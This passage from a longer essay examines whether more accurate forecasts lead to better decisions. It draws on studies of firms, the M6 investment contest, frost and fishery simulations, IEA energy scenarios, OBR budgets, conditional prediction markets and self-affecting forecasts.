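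They apply the idea to two decisions by President Obama. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, officials gave him estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, ranging from 40% to 95% and averaging 69%. Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Bin Laden was there, so Obama's judgment scored 0.74 standard deviations worse than the mean, even though the raid succeeded. In 2009, Obama doubted that sending 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan would stabilise the country. Most of his senior advisers supported the plan, which failed to contain the Taliban. Obama's judgment looks better than theirs here, but he approved the plan anyway.

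The Afghan case is closer to the retailer's problem because the effect of the extra troops was a consequence of Obama's choice, whereas bin Laden's whereabouts didn't depend on what he chose. But nobody in the debate over the troops is known to have given a probability, so the comparison rests on memoirs and reporting.

Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that one or two cases are weak evidence of anyone's skill. In their example, a leader correctly estimates a 75% chance of success, while the typical adviser estimates 50%. The policy will still fail a quarter of the time, and the leader will then look like the worse judge. Over ten independent decisions like this one, the adviser would still have about a 22% chance of getting the better average Brier score. Over fifty, the chance would be about 3%. Few leaders make fifty major decisions for which everyone involved has written down a probability.

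Leaders can also get forecasts of their own options from other people. The bin Laden case suggests that they sometimes should, since Obama would have been closer to the truth if he had adopted his officials' average estimate. A company can ask its regional managers what would happen if it closed the shops, or commission a conditional forecast from outsiders. However, the managers' estimates are internal forecasts, and outsiders can help only if they know about the plan, which may be impossible if it is secret.

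Choosing well among published forecasts is not enough, because they leave out what the strategist's own actions will do. Someone inside the organisation has to estimate that or arrange for an estimate, though it doesn't have to be the strategist. A leader whose advisers forecast better can rely on them, and the way to find out whether they do is for everyone, including the leader, to write down a probability before each decision.

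## Do more accurate forecasts lead to better decisions?

A user who applies the cost-loss rule perfectly will, on average, do at least as well with a better forecast. Real users may ignore a forecast, misread it, or act on it badly, so we need evidence to know how much they gain from accuracy. That evidence comes from company accounts, an investment contest, and simulations of farms and fisheries.

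### Forecast errors and profits in Japan

Each winter, the Japanese Cabinet Office asked listed companies how fast they expected the economy to grow in the fiscal year starting in April. *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* (Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) matched the answers from 1989 to 2015 with the companies' accounts. About 1,000 large firms replied each year, around 40% of those asked. In the years when the survey recorded which department replied, two-thirds of the replies came from planning, strategy or general management, so the forecasts were probably close to what the firms' leaders expected.

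Firms seem to have acted on these forecasts. When a firm forecast growth one percentage point higher, its workforce grew by about 0.2 points more the next year and its investment by about 2.4 points more, though the investment estimate is less certain. These estimates compare each firm with its own record in other years and remove whatever affected all firms in the same year, so the pattern could not result from some firms always being better run or from a national boom.

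Each extra percentage point of error in the growth forecast went with profits about 8% lower. Relative to average profit, the loss was about 10% for each point of excess optimism and 6% for each point of excess pessimism. Tanaka and colleagues propose that this is because optimists hire and invest too much and pessimists too little. Consistent with this, among firms that didn't export, the estimated loss was about three times as large for those whose share prices reacted strongly to GDP announcements as for the others, though both estimates are imprecise.

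The size of the effect is a reason for caution, because it seems larger than mistakes in hiring and investment would explain. A workforce that is a quarter of a percent too large should cost a company very little, and so should a slightly excessive investment budget. An inaccurate GDP forecast may therefore be a sign of other misjudgments in the same year, such as setting the wrong prices or ordering too much stock.

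Tanaka and colleagues also checked whether poor management could explain both the bad forecasts and the low profits. If it did, a firm's average error over the previous five years should predict its profits better than its latest error, because management changes slowly. Only the latest error predicted profits. But this check used about a third of the observations, and its estimate of the five-year average's effect was too imprecise to rule out a large one. They also found that a firm's profits in a given year were unrelated to the error in the forecast it made that year for the following year, which suggests that low profits don't simply cause bad forecasts.

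### Did the firms need skill, or a newspaper?

A company doesn't have to forecast national growth itself, because professionals publish forecasts of it. The Japanese result is therefore weaker evidence that strategists need forecasting skill than it first appears. Tanaka and colleagues measured how far each firm's forecast was from the average in Consensus Forecasts, a regular survey of professional forecasters. The typical gap was 0.55 points, while the firms' average error was 1.54 points.

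A firm that adopts the professional average can't reduce its error by more than the distance between that average and its own forecast. Copying would therefore have cut the average error by at most 0.55 points, leaving about one point of error that the professionals shared. Even if the link between forecast error and profits were entirely causal, a 0.55-point reduction would be worth only 4% to 5% of profit.

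The real benefit was probably smaller. Individual professionals had slightly lower average errors than the firms, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their squared errors were significantly lower because they made fewer extreme forecasts, so a firm that copied them would mainly have avoided its own occasional extreme forecasts.

The firms whose forecasts were closest to the professional average tended to be larger, older and more productive, and banks tended to own more of their shares. Japanese banks have often been closely involved in their clients' planning, and most of the professionals in the survey work for banks and other financial institutions. Some of the apparently skilful firms may therefore have taken their forecast from a bank that owns their shares.

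The study does not directly test whether firms whose forecasts stayed close to the professionals' earned more. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the professionals forecast the calendar year and the firms forecast the fiscal year. Still, the evidence supports planning on the consensus forecast more than it supports employing someone to forecast GDP.

### A forecast that nobody else publishes

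But outsiders rarely forecast a company's own sales. In *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?*, Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues (2025) studied how over 20,000 British firms forecast both GDP and their own turnover. The forecasts come from Office for National Statistics surveys in 2017, after the vote to leave the European Union, and in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The surveys also asked twelve questions about management, such as whether the firm monitors its performance and sets targets, and each firm got a score from 0 to 1 based on its answers.

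Better-managed firms forecast both more accurately, but the difference was much larger for turnover. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of management scores went with

- a GDP error 0.28 points smaller, about 5% of the average error, and
- a turnover error 3.5 points smaller, about 20% of the average error.

When Bloom and colleagues controlled for industry, location, size, age, ownership and managers' education, the GDP difference halved, but the turnover difference grew to about 4.3 points. Better-managed firms were also more confident in their turnover forecasts, which suggests they knew they were good at forecasting turnover.

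Good management makes little difference to a GDP forecast, which any firm can look up, and a larger difference to a sales forecast, which depends on knowing the firm's customers and orders. This pattern fits a division of labour in which a strategist borrows the GDP forecast but still needs somebody inside the company to forecast sales.

Firms that made larger errors in forecasting either GDP or their own turnover later had slower employment growth up to 2022 and were less likely to survive. Larger turnover errors were also associated with weaker profit growth, but GDP errors had no detectable link with it, in contrast to the Japanese result.

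The findings on turnover forecasts are hard to interpret because a firm's forecast error partly reflects how well the firm did. If a firm unexpectedly loses its main customer, its sales fall far below the forecast and it may then lay off staff or close. The firm would appear in the data as a bad forecaster that went on to do badly, even if nobody could have foreseen the loss. Errors in GDP forecasts don't have this problem, since one ordinary firm's troubles barely affect national growth.

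Bloom and colleagues conclude that well-managed firms make better forecasts "and as a consequence better business decisions". But they acknowledge in a footnote that their results are correlations and can't separate cause from effect. They also didn't observe the decisions, only how the firms fared afterwards.

### Good forecasters who were not good investors

Company accounts can't show how a particular forecast led to a particular choice. The M6 contest came closer by asking the same people for both a forecast and a choice. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes how teams competed for $300,000 in prizes over twelve four-week rounds, starting in March 2022. The contest covered shares in 50 large American companies, along with 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares.

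In each round, a team gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on. It also submitted a portfolio, which could include bets that prices would fall. The organisers scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for ordered categories. They scored the portfolios by return divided by risk, measured by how much the return varied from day to day.

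Both benchmarks were simple: the forecasting one gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, and the investment one held equal amounts of all 100 assets. Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark, and 11 beat both. That is about as many as would be expected by chance if the two abilities were unrelated.

Among the 138 of these teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04. Makridakis and colleagues found a higher correlation among teams near the top of the combined ranking. It reached 0.7 for the best 20% but was only 0.12 for the best 5% (about seven teams), and they call the link weak overall. Selecting teams by combined rank can also change the correlation between the two scores, so the 0.7 is poor evidence that accuracy helped.

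One reason for the missing link is that stock markets are hard to predict. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market by picking shares. In a nearly efficient market, a team can get a respectable forecasting score by putting every probability close to 20%, but those forecasts are almost no help in choosing which shares to buy. None of the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the benchmark's forecasting score by more than 2.2%. Most teams scored worse than the benchmark, and even the 38 that beat it were overconfident when they gave high probabilities. The forecasting scores therefore depended on teams' overconfidence as well as their knowledge.

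This explanation applies less well outside markets. Investors trade on useful information until the price changes and the advantage disappears, but a river doesn't become harder to forecast because many warehouse owners are watching it.

Many teams also treated forecasting and investing as separate tasks. Makridakis and colleagues worked out which ranking of the assets would have justified each portfolio, and compared it with the team's stated forecast. The average correlation between the two was 0.32, and for a quarter of submissions it was about zero or negative. The fifteen most successful investors did not put more money into the assets they forecast most accurately.

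To see what the forecasts could have achieved, the organisers rebuilt the portfolios. They combined each team's forecasts with a standard model of risk and calculated the holdings that should give the best return for the risk. In the version below, they also tried to match the team's chosen level of risk, though the rebuilt portfolios usually carried less. The figures are median returns divided by risk, with submissions grouped by how well their forecasts ranked the assets.

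| Accuracy of the forecasts | Team's own portfolio | Portfolio rebuilt from the same forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate fifth | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Second fifth | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Middle fifth | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Most accurate fifth | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Following the forecasts more closely nearly doubled the result when they were good and doubled the loss when they were bad. The teams' own portfolios also did better when their forecasts ranked the assets well, so accuracy did help within a round. But the groups were formed in hindsight, and a team choosing its portfolio didn't know which row of the table it would be in. The lack of a link over the whole year suggests that few teams stayed in the bottom row for long.

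The same treatment raised the average return relative to risk of the year's ten best forecasters from 0.23 to 0.87, but lowered that of the ten best investors from 2.05 to 0.65. The investors' success therefore hadn't come from their stated forecasts, and Makridakis and colleagues suspect that luck played a part.

One year is too short to separate luck from skill in investing. Many teams also lost interest. Only 26 of the original 163 submitted new entries in every round, and 39 kept their first entry all year. So M6 doesn't show that accuracy is useless. It does suggest that turning forecasts into decisions is a separate skill from making or choosing them, because the best forecasters could have built better portfolios from their own forecasts.

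### Equal scores, unequal costs

Even if every user acts on the forecast perfectly, the forecast with the better score may not lead to better decisions. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) found this for weather forecasts in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*. They compared the European Centre's physical model with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each model supplied 50 possible outcomes for each date in 2021, up to 15 days ahead.

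The two did about equally well on a standard score for temperature forecasts. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers deciding whether to protect their crops from frost. Each grower lost money by leaving plants exposed in a damaging frost or by paying for protection that turned out to be unnecessary. The growers differed in the temperature at which their plants died, from −4°C to 4°C, and in how costly each mistake was.

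The machine-learning model's 15-day-ahead forecasts reduced costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy plants but raised them by up to 11% for growers of sensitive ones. The standard score did not show this difference because it covers the whole range of temperatures. A grower whose plants die at −4°C needs good forecasts of hard frosts but loses nothing from an error on a mild night.

Results for the other tasks were mixed. For heat protection, the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 9% when only very high temperatures were dangerous, and it did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. For wind farms deciding how much power to promise, the two models led to nearly the same costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest the costs were similar because the wind decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, which makes an overall score a better guide to that decision.

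These percentages are the largest differences across many combinations of plants and costs in a single year, so chance probably exaggerates some of them. They also come from long-range forecasts, whereas a grower deciding whether to light heaters tonight needs tomorrow's forecast. Raeth and Ludwig found no usable published account of real users' costs, so they invented plausible ones. They also checked each model against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which makes the models harder to compare.

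The reversal in rankings matters more than the exact figures. A user comparing these models by overall score would have seen almost no difference and might have picked the more expensive one. Accuracy still helped every simulated grower, but only near the temperature at which that grower's plants died.

### How the best forecast can lead to overfishing

A grower's decision to light heaters doesn't affect whether frost comes, but a fishery manager's decisions change the fish stock that the model forecasts. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) simulated fisheries where this allowed a model with much better forecasts than its rival to lead to much worse results.

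In one simulation, a manager has to balance fishing for bass and herring against protecting cormorants, which eat herring. The manager chooses a level of fishing at the start and can't change it. The more accurate of two models correctly forecasts that bass and cormorant numbers will decline steadily under the policy based on it, and that policy achieves only 38% of the best attainable value. The other model forecasts too many bass and too few cormorants, yet the policy based on it achieves almost the best attainable value.

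A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a fish stock grows fastest when 50,000 tonnes are left in the sea after each season, and adds 10,000 tonnes a year at that level. The manager can catch those 10,000 tonnes every year without shrinking the stock.

- One model correctly finds that 50,000 tonnes is the best level, but forecasts growth of 20,000 tonnes. Its forecasts are badly wrong every year, and the manager catches 10,000 tonnes.
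- Another model puts the best level at 30,000 tonnes and forecasts growth of 8,400 tonnes there, which is exactly right. Its forecasts come true every year, and the manager catches 8,400 tonnes.

A good quota depends on knowing the stock size at which growth peaks, and a model can be right about that while being wrong about how much the stock will grow. The manager who uses the accurate model has no reason to doubt it, because its forecasts are right every season and the stock never recovers to the level at which the manager would discover that the model is wrong about the peak.

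Boettiger simulated a similar choice between two models of a single species, with the manager setting a new quota each year. The more accurate model led to the worse policy. It also forecast the unfished stock better, so even a test without fishing would have favoured it.

In Boettiger's study of a fishery, learning from experience led to worse decisions. The manager started out 99% confident in the model with the better policy and updated that belief as observations came in. The observations fit the other model better, so the manager came to rely on it. Learning reduced the value of the fishery by a reported 58% with two candidate models, and by 32% with 42, compared with using the better policy throughout.

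In the flood example, a study could be worthless but never harmful because the calculation assumed that the company's probabilities were calibrated and that it knew what each option would cost. In the fishery, every model the manager considered was wrong, and the observations favored the one with the best forecasts, not the one with the best quota. The true model would have forecast at least as well as any other and also produced the best policy, but real managers never have it.

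The simulations prove that this trap is possible, but Boettiger says they can't show how common it is. His main remedy is to consider a wider range of models. The danger should be smaller where the user's decision doesn't affect the outcome, as with rain or frost. It is more serious for a central bank choosing an interest rate or a retailer closing shops. For them, a good forecasting record under past policies is weak evidence that forecasts of a different policy's effects will be accurate.

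### The 2026 dispute over forecasting's usefulness

The difference between accurate forecasts and better decisions was also at issue in a 2026 dispute over the charge that heavy funding for forecasting had produced no demonstrable gains. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, defended the field with partly confidential evidence. The director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, contributed an account from government. Both have an interest in the answer because their organisations benefit when funders and officials value forecasting. People who want the same grants for other work have the opposite interest.

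Confidential evidence may be sound, but outsiders can't check the two things that matter most: whether officials would have made the same choice without the forecast, and how many other forecasts nobody used. An independent reviewer could examine both without publishing the details. A firsthand account from government can show that officials read a forecast and found it helpful, but they may have found it helpful only because it confirmed what they had already decided.

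Even if more accurate forecasts greatly improved decisions, the improvement would be hard to demonstrate. Many forecasts don't change which choice is best, and when one does, a few outcomes aren't enough to tell whether the change was wise.

A fair test would give forecasts to randomly chosen teams of decision-makers and withhold them from the rest. The teams would write down their preferred option before the forecasts arrived, to show which choices changed, and then record the results over many decisions. None of the studies of firms, investors, growers or fisheries did this. A funder would also have to compare any gain with the cost of the forecasts. Organisations that ask for grants to improve decisions are well placed to run such a test, and until they do, funders have good reason to treat private success stories as weak evidence.

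## Does the published forecast answer the question the decision asks?

An accurate forecast can still mislead a user who needed to predict something slightly different. Suppose a roofing supplier in Leeds has to decide whether to rent a second warehouse from October 2027, and finds a respected forecast that British construction will grow by 3% in 2027. Before asking how good the forecaster is, the supplier should compare the forecast with its decision on five points.

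Comparing a forecast with the decision should start with the event being forecast. A forecast of "construction", for example, probably includes roads and office blocks, which need few roof tiles. The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened, should show what the forecast covers and which data will count as the outcome. The choice of data can matter even for economic growth. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, compared forecasts based on the International Monetary Fund's figures with those of a statistical model. For autumn forecasts of the current year, the IMF-based method typically did better when outcomes were measured with IMF data, and the model did better when they were measured with OECD data. Definitions differ far more in forecasts of AI timelines.

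The forecast may cover a different period from the one that matters to the decision. A growth figure for 2027 normally compares the whole year with the whole of 2026, so it can be 3% even if building is already falling when the lease begins. The population may differ too, and a national figure can hide a slump in Yorkshire. The forecast may also assume a policy, such as a housing subsidy that ministers have announced but not funded.

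Finally, the supplier needs to know whether the forecast is a median or a mean. Suppose a landlord has a 90% chance of €1 million in storm repairs next year and a 10% chance of €11 million. The median cost is €1 million, but the mean is €2 million. A landlord who budgets the median every year will have enough money in most years but will fall short by an average of €10 million per decade. Forecasters often publish a single figure without saying which it is, and sometimes the figure comes from a scenario and is neither.

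### Solar scenarios that readers took for forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly wealthy countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year, and critics have long mocked its solar figures. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from the campaign group Greenpeace's outlet Unearthed, reports that the 2002 to 2010 editions projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, when it actually added 50.

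The IEA replies that it wasn't forecasting. In the questions and answers published with its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it answers "None of them" when asked which scenario forecasts the future. The Stated Policies Scenario follows the policies governments have announced, as far as detailed measures support them. Those policies will change, and the agency doesn't try to guess how. It attributes the gap in its solar figures to later policies, such as China's much stronger solar targets after 2007.

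This is a fair reply to anyone who used the scenario as a prediction, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Koomey describes the main scenario in older editions as a more or less constant policy environment, in which governments renew expiring policies. He still found the solar projections puzzling, given how mass-produced technologies have developed in the past. A study summarised in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth. If later policies were the only reason for the gap, scenarios with more ambitious policies should have come much closer to actual growth. The study also found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the problem did not extend to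 the whole Outlook.

The IEA's scenarios depend on assumptions about technology as well as policy. In the 2025 edition, summarised in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in place and takes a "cautious perspective" on how fast new technologies spread. In that scenario, solar additions to the power sector stay at about 540 gigawatts a year until 2035. The Stated Policies Scenario adds formal proposals and assumes lower barriers to new technology. A third scenario starts from net-zero emissions in 2050 and works backwards to what would have to happen to get there.

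*IEA*, an article by Evans (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains that the first of these, "current policies", amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon the policies they have planned. The name makes it sound like a neutral baseline, but a company that adopts it as the likely future is betting on both policy reversals and slow adoption.

People with opposite views of the energy transition make this mistake. Mills, in *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, welcomes the same scenario as a more realistic baseline because oil use keeps rising in it, and refers to the Stated Policies Scenario's "forecast levels of oil demand". The solar trade press has called the Outlook a forecast too. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) also quotes the agency's description of it as the world's most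 authoritative source of energy-market "analysis and projections", which probably encourages the mistake. Newspaper headlines can leave out the conditions behind a projection, as in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), where only the article explains that the projections depend on governments following through on their announced policies.

The agency does publish a forecast of renewable energy, in a separate report. According to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026), the latest edition forecasts almost 4,800 gigawatts of new renewable capacity between 2026 and 2031, more than three-quarters of it solar. That is roughly 600 gigawatts of solar a year. A manufacturer planning a panel factory for 2029 should start from this forecast instead of the 540 gigawatts in the Current Policies Scenario. The forecast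 ends too early for a factory that will open in 2035, so the manufacturer would have to use another source or assign its own probabilities to the policies.

A company should also check whether the forecast covers the market its decision concerns. In the 2025 Stated Policies Scenario, American renewable capacity in 2035 is 30% lower than in the previous edition, while the world total continues to grow rapidly. A manufacturer that sells only in the United States would learn little about its market from the world total.

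### Budgets that assume governments keep their word

The policy problem is different for official budget forecasts, because the forecaster may have no choice about what to assume. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts government borrowing and debt. The IFS, a British research institute that studies public finances, explained in a 2023 article that the OBR has to take the government's published plans at face value. The OBR therefore had to assume that fuel duty would rise with inflation every year, although the duty had not done so since 2010, and to accept spending plans that always show lower spending a few years ahead than governments ever achieve.

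Both assumptions make the public finances look healthier than they are likely to be. According to the article, they account for a fairly large part of the over-optimism in the OBR's fiscal forecasts. The OBR's economic forecasts were also too optimistic on average, so correcting the policy assumptions would not have removed the whole error.

An investor can keep a forecast's economics and correct its policy assumption if the forecaster publishes the size of that assumption's effect. Suppose an official forecast shows debt falling by £3 billion in the fifth year, and £5 billion of that year's revenue comes from planned rises in fuel duty. If the investor thinks there is an 80% chance that ministers will cancel the rises, expected revenue is £4 billion lower, and the investor should expect debt to rise by £1 billion. This correction is harder to make with the solar scenarios, because they combine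 assumptions about policy with assumptions about how fast technology spreads, and a user may not be able to separate them.

The OBR's assumption suits other users, such as a member of parliament who wants to know whether the government's plans meet its own fiscal rules and so needs a forecast that takes those plans as given. The IFS article suggests that governments should be more realistic about their plans, or that the OBR should be free to use its own view of what will happen. Replacing the official forecast with the OBR's own view would help investors, but the member of parliament would lose the figure that tests the plans, so publishing both forecasts would serve both users.

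### Putting a range around a borrowed number

Even when a forecast predicts what the decision depends on, a single figure doesn't give the user a probability to compare with the one at which they would act. Becker and colleagues checked the main forecasting reports of the G7 central banks and found that those of Canada, France and Germany did not quantify their uncertainty. They propose building a range from the forecaster's past errors, which doesn't require access to the forecaster's model.

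They apply the method to the IMF's forecasts of growth and inflation. For one country and one variable, a user takes the errors from the last 11 years, using only forecasts made equally far ahead, and sorts them by size, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. The 50% range is the new forecast plus or minus the sixth smallest error, and the 80% range is the forecast plus or minus the ninth smallest.

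Suppose the errors, in percentage points, were

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, **0.7**, 0.9, 1.1, **1.4**, 2.0, 6.5.

If the new forecast is 1.5% growth, then

- the 50% range is 1.5 ± 0.7, or 0.8% to 2.2%, and
- the 80% range is 1.5 ± 1.4, or 0.1% to 2.9%.

A company that would breach its loan terms if growth fell below 0.1% can now put the chance of that at about 10%, because the remaining 20% is split equally between the two sides. If the company acts on any risk above 5%, it should talk to its bank. It could not have known this from the 1.5% alone.

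The 6.5-point error could come from a pandemic year. Neither range would change if it were 20, because the method uses only the sixth and ninth errors. A range built from squared errors would depend heavily on it. The square root of the average squared error is 2.2 points with the bad year and 1.0 without it, so the user would have to decide whether to leave that year out.

Becker and colleagues chose the details of the method using data up to 2012 and tested it on data from 2013 to 2023. Close to 80% of outcomes fell inside the 80% ranges, and close to half fell inside the 50% ranges. The IMF-based ranges scored about as well as those from more complicated statistical models, and tended to do better for growth. The difference was statistically significant in four of 24 comparisons, always in favour of the IMF-based ranges. But eleven years is a short test, and the seven economies tend to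 suffer the same shocks, so the results are weaker evidence than they would be if the economies were independent.

To judge how far off a forecast might be, a user needs the errors of past forecasts made equally far ahead. The ranges were much narrower for the current year than for the next, so a user who applied the usual error of autumn forecasts for the current year to a forecast for next year would be far too confident.

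The method also assumes that the forecaster errs equally in both directions. That seems tolerable for the IMF's forecasts, but it would fail badly for a range built around the old solar projections, because outcomes were consistently higher. Becker and colleagues tried keeping the direction of each error instead, but with so few years of data, the ranges often contained noticeably fewer outcomes than they should. When the record is short and the errors run mostly one way, a user may do better to correct the central figure first and treat any range as rough.

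### Why a correct conditional forecast can favour the wrong choice

For many decisions, people need a forecast of what will happen if they act. Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast, which seems to provide this, can make the worse option look better.

Suppose a company is equally likely to face good times or bad times. Its board dismisses the chief executive in 80% of bad times and 20% of good times. Profit is 100 in good times and 40 in bad times, and dismissal adds 10 in either case.

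| | Bad times | Good times | Expected profit given this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board dismisses | 50 | 110 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 110 = 62 |
| Board retains | 40 | 100 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 100 = 88 |

Profit is 10 higher with dismissal in both columns, yet expected profit is 26 lower when the board dismisses, because most dismissals happen in bad times. Without the benefit of dismissal, companies that dismiss would average 52, which is 36 less than those that retain. The extra 10 reduces that gap to 26.

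An investor who hears that the board has dismissed the chief executive should expect a profit of 62. The board, however, needs to compare average profits under dismissal and retention, assuming the same mix of good and bad times for both. Those averages are 80 with dismissal and 70 with retention. If the board reads the conditional forecasts as the effects of its choice, it will keep a chief executive it should have dismissed.

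A good track record doesn't protect the board, because forecasts of 62 and 88 would match the average outcomes year after year. The board could instead ask the forecaster what they would infer about the company from a dismissal. If they would infer that times are bad, the forecast reflects both that news and the effect of the dismissal. The board could then ask for separate forecasts for good and bad times, which would show the dismissal's benefit of 10 in each.

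Modellers can avoid the problem by setting the condition themselves. In an energy model, the modeller adds the policy directly, so nobody has to ask what kind of government would adopt it. The difference between runs with and without the policy is then its effect, provided the model is right and nothing else has changed. But the IEA's two policy scenarios also differ in how easily new technology spreads, so the gap between them isn't the effect of policy alone.

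### Can conditional markets be trusted to guide decisions?

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed basing government decisions on conditional prediction markets, a system he calls futarchy. In the company's case, one market would trade on profit if the board dismisses and another on profit if it retains. The board would choose the option with the higher price. The organiser would then cancel the market for the option the board didn't choose and refund its traders.

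Several bloggers have objected that these prices reflect what an event would indicate as well as what it would cause. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015) imagines that Kim Jong-Un's remaining in power makes both Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on the United States more likely. A market would then show a higher risk of attack if Clinton wins, even if electing her doesn't cause one. The blogger dynomight makes the same objection in *Prediction market does not imply causation* and again in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. The latter argues that even if one event has a 90% chance when another is observed, we can't infer what would happen if someone brought that other event about.

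The problem can persist even if everyone promises to obey the market, so that only the price can influence the choice. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses an experiment that shows this. Bolton Bailey set up markets on two coins. Coin A landed heads 60% of the time. Coin B was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A day before trading closed, Bailey would reveal which kind coin B was. Bailey would then flip the coin with the higher price. Contracts on that coin paid $1 for heads, and traders in the other coin got their money back.

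Traders bid the price of coin B far above that of coin A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. This made sense because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, A would be flipped instead, and buyers of B would get a refund, so they would lose money only in unusual cases.

The prices were right by the time trading closed, because everyone knew which type coin B was. Dynomight replied with a version where the bias can last until the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading closes and an equal chance that the organiser reveals coin B's type. Half the time, trading closes before the reveal, and the organiser flips B because its price is higher. Otherwise, the organiser flips B only if it is the heads coin. B is therefore flipped in 79.5% of cases and lands heads in 59% of all cases, so a contract on it is worth 59/79.5, or about 74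 cents. The market would price B above even a coin that landed heads 70% of the time.

Hanson accepts that both sets of prices are biased. He argues that the bias needs a particular sequence, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then makes the decision. Organisers can break that sequence in several ways:

- They can let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market. If directors who have seen the accounts can trade, the prices will already reflect bad times, and a dismissal will reveal less.
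- They can announce the timing just before the decision, so that traders know no further information will influence it.
- If nobody knows when the decision will come, they can hold a market at each possible moment and include waiting as an option.

These remedies seem sound for the coins, where the organiser controls all the information. They are harder to apply to a board, whose members may learn something in a private conversation just before they vote. Directors may also refuse to trade on what they know, or trade to push the decision their way.

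Another option is to run separate markets for good and bad times, but the number of markets grows quickly with each fact added. Ten yes-or-no facts that might influence both the decision and the outcome would give 1,024 combinations, each with its own pair of markets. The organiser would cancel nearly all of them, as a commenter on *Prediction markets are confounded* pointed out, and traders might not bother to trade in them.

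Randomising some decisions is the cleanest remedy. Suppose the company announces that a lottery will make 5% of its decisions of this kind, and that contracts will pay out only in those cases. The lottery's choice doesn't depend on whether times are good or bad, so traders should price dismissal at 80 and retention at 70. The lottery would pick the worse option half the time and lose 10 each time it did, an average loss of 0.25 across all decisions. That loss is worth accepting if the prices improve the other 95% of decisions.

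But few boards would dismiss a chief executive by lottery. Traders would also have little reason to study a contract with a 97.5% chance of being void, since it pays out only if the lottery makes the decision and picks that contract's option. Larger payouts could restore their interest, as could letting them use a single pool of money across many markets, of which the organiser settles only a few at random. The method suits a retailer with hundreds of similar decisions about shops much better than a government considering a war. The same commenter noted that many political choices are one-off events for a whole country, which makes a randomised trial very hard to run.

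### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast may also affect the event it describes, because people read it and act. In 2023 the OBR's forecasts were the main constraint on the British chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, and the IFS article suggests that later forecasts could determine whether he had room for a tax cut before the election. Suppose the OBR forecasts that he will be £12 billion below his borrowing limit, and he responds with a £10 billion tax cut, which leaves £2 billion. The forecast was right under the policy in force when the OBR made it, but anyone who planned on £12 billion would be wrong by £10 billion.

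Critics of the IEA claim a larger effect. In pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, Hans-Josef Fell, the group's president and a former member of the German parliament, alleges that the Outlook steers investment into fossil fuels and nuclear power and holds back renewables. Teske notes in *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020* that governments and companies frequently use the Outlook, so it plausibly has some influence. But Fell campaigns for renewable energy, and it is much harder to show what people would have built without a projection than to show that they read it. Solar power also grew far faster than projected, so any such effect was too weak to make the projections come true.

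Warnings often turn out wrong because people act on them. Suppose a region would have 1,000 flu admissions without any forecast, and every 100 admissions in a published forecast prompt enough vaccinations to prevent 50. If the forecaster publishes 1,000, there will be 500 admissions, and the forecast will look twice as high as it should have been. The only forecast that would match the outcome is 667, because it prompts enough vaccinations to prevent 333.

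The two figures suit different decisions. A hospital deciding how many beds to prepare should use 667 if that is the published forecast, since that is how many patients will come. A health agency deciding whether to pay for vaccines needs the 1,000, because that is how many patients would come without them. If the forecaster publishes the 1,000 as a warning, the hospital has to estimate the public's response before it can use the number, and anyone who compares the warning with the 500 admissions will wrongly conclude that the forecaster exaggerated.

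When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose a parts maker has a 10% chance of going bankrupt if its customers stay and a 60% chance if they leave, and they will leave if a well-known credit forecaster puts the risk above 30%. A forecast of either 10% or 60% would be calibrated once published. A customer who reads 60% may be right to leave, even if the company was sound before the forecast was published, because the other customers have read it too.

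## How can a user tell which forecaster is better?

Suppose two services publish a daily probability of dangerous wind at a port, which has to secure its cranes before the wind arrives. Both forecasts cover exactly the event, place and time that matter to the port, but it still has to find out which service is more accurate.

### Making the comparison fair

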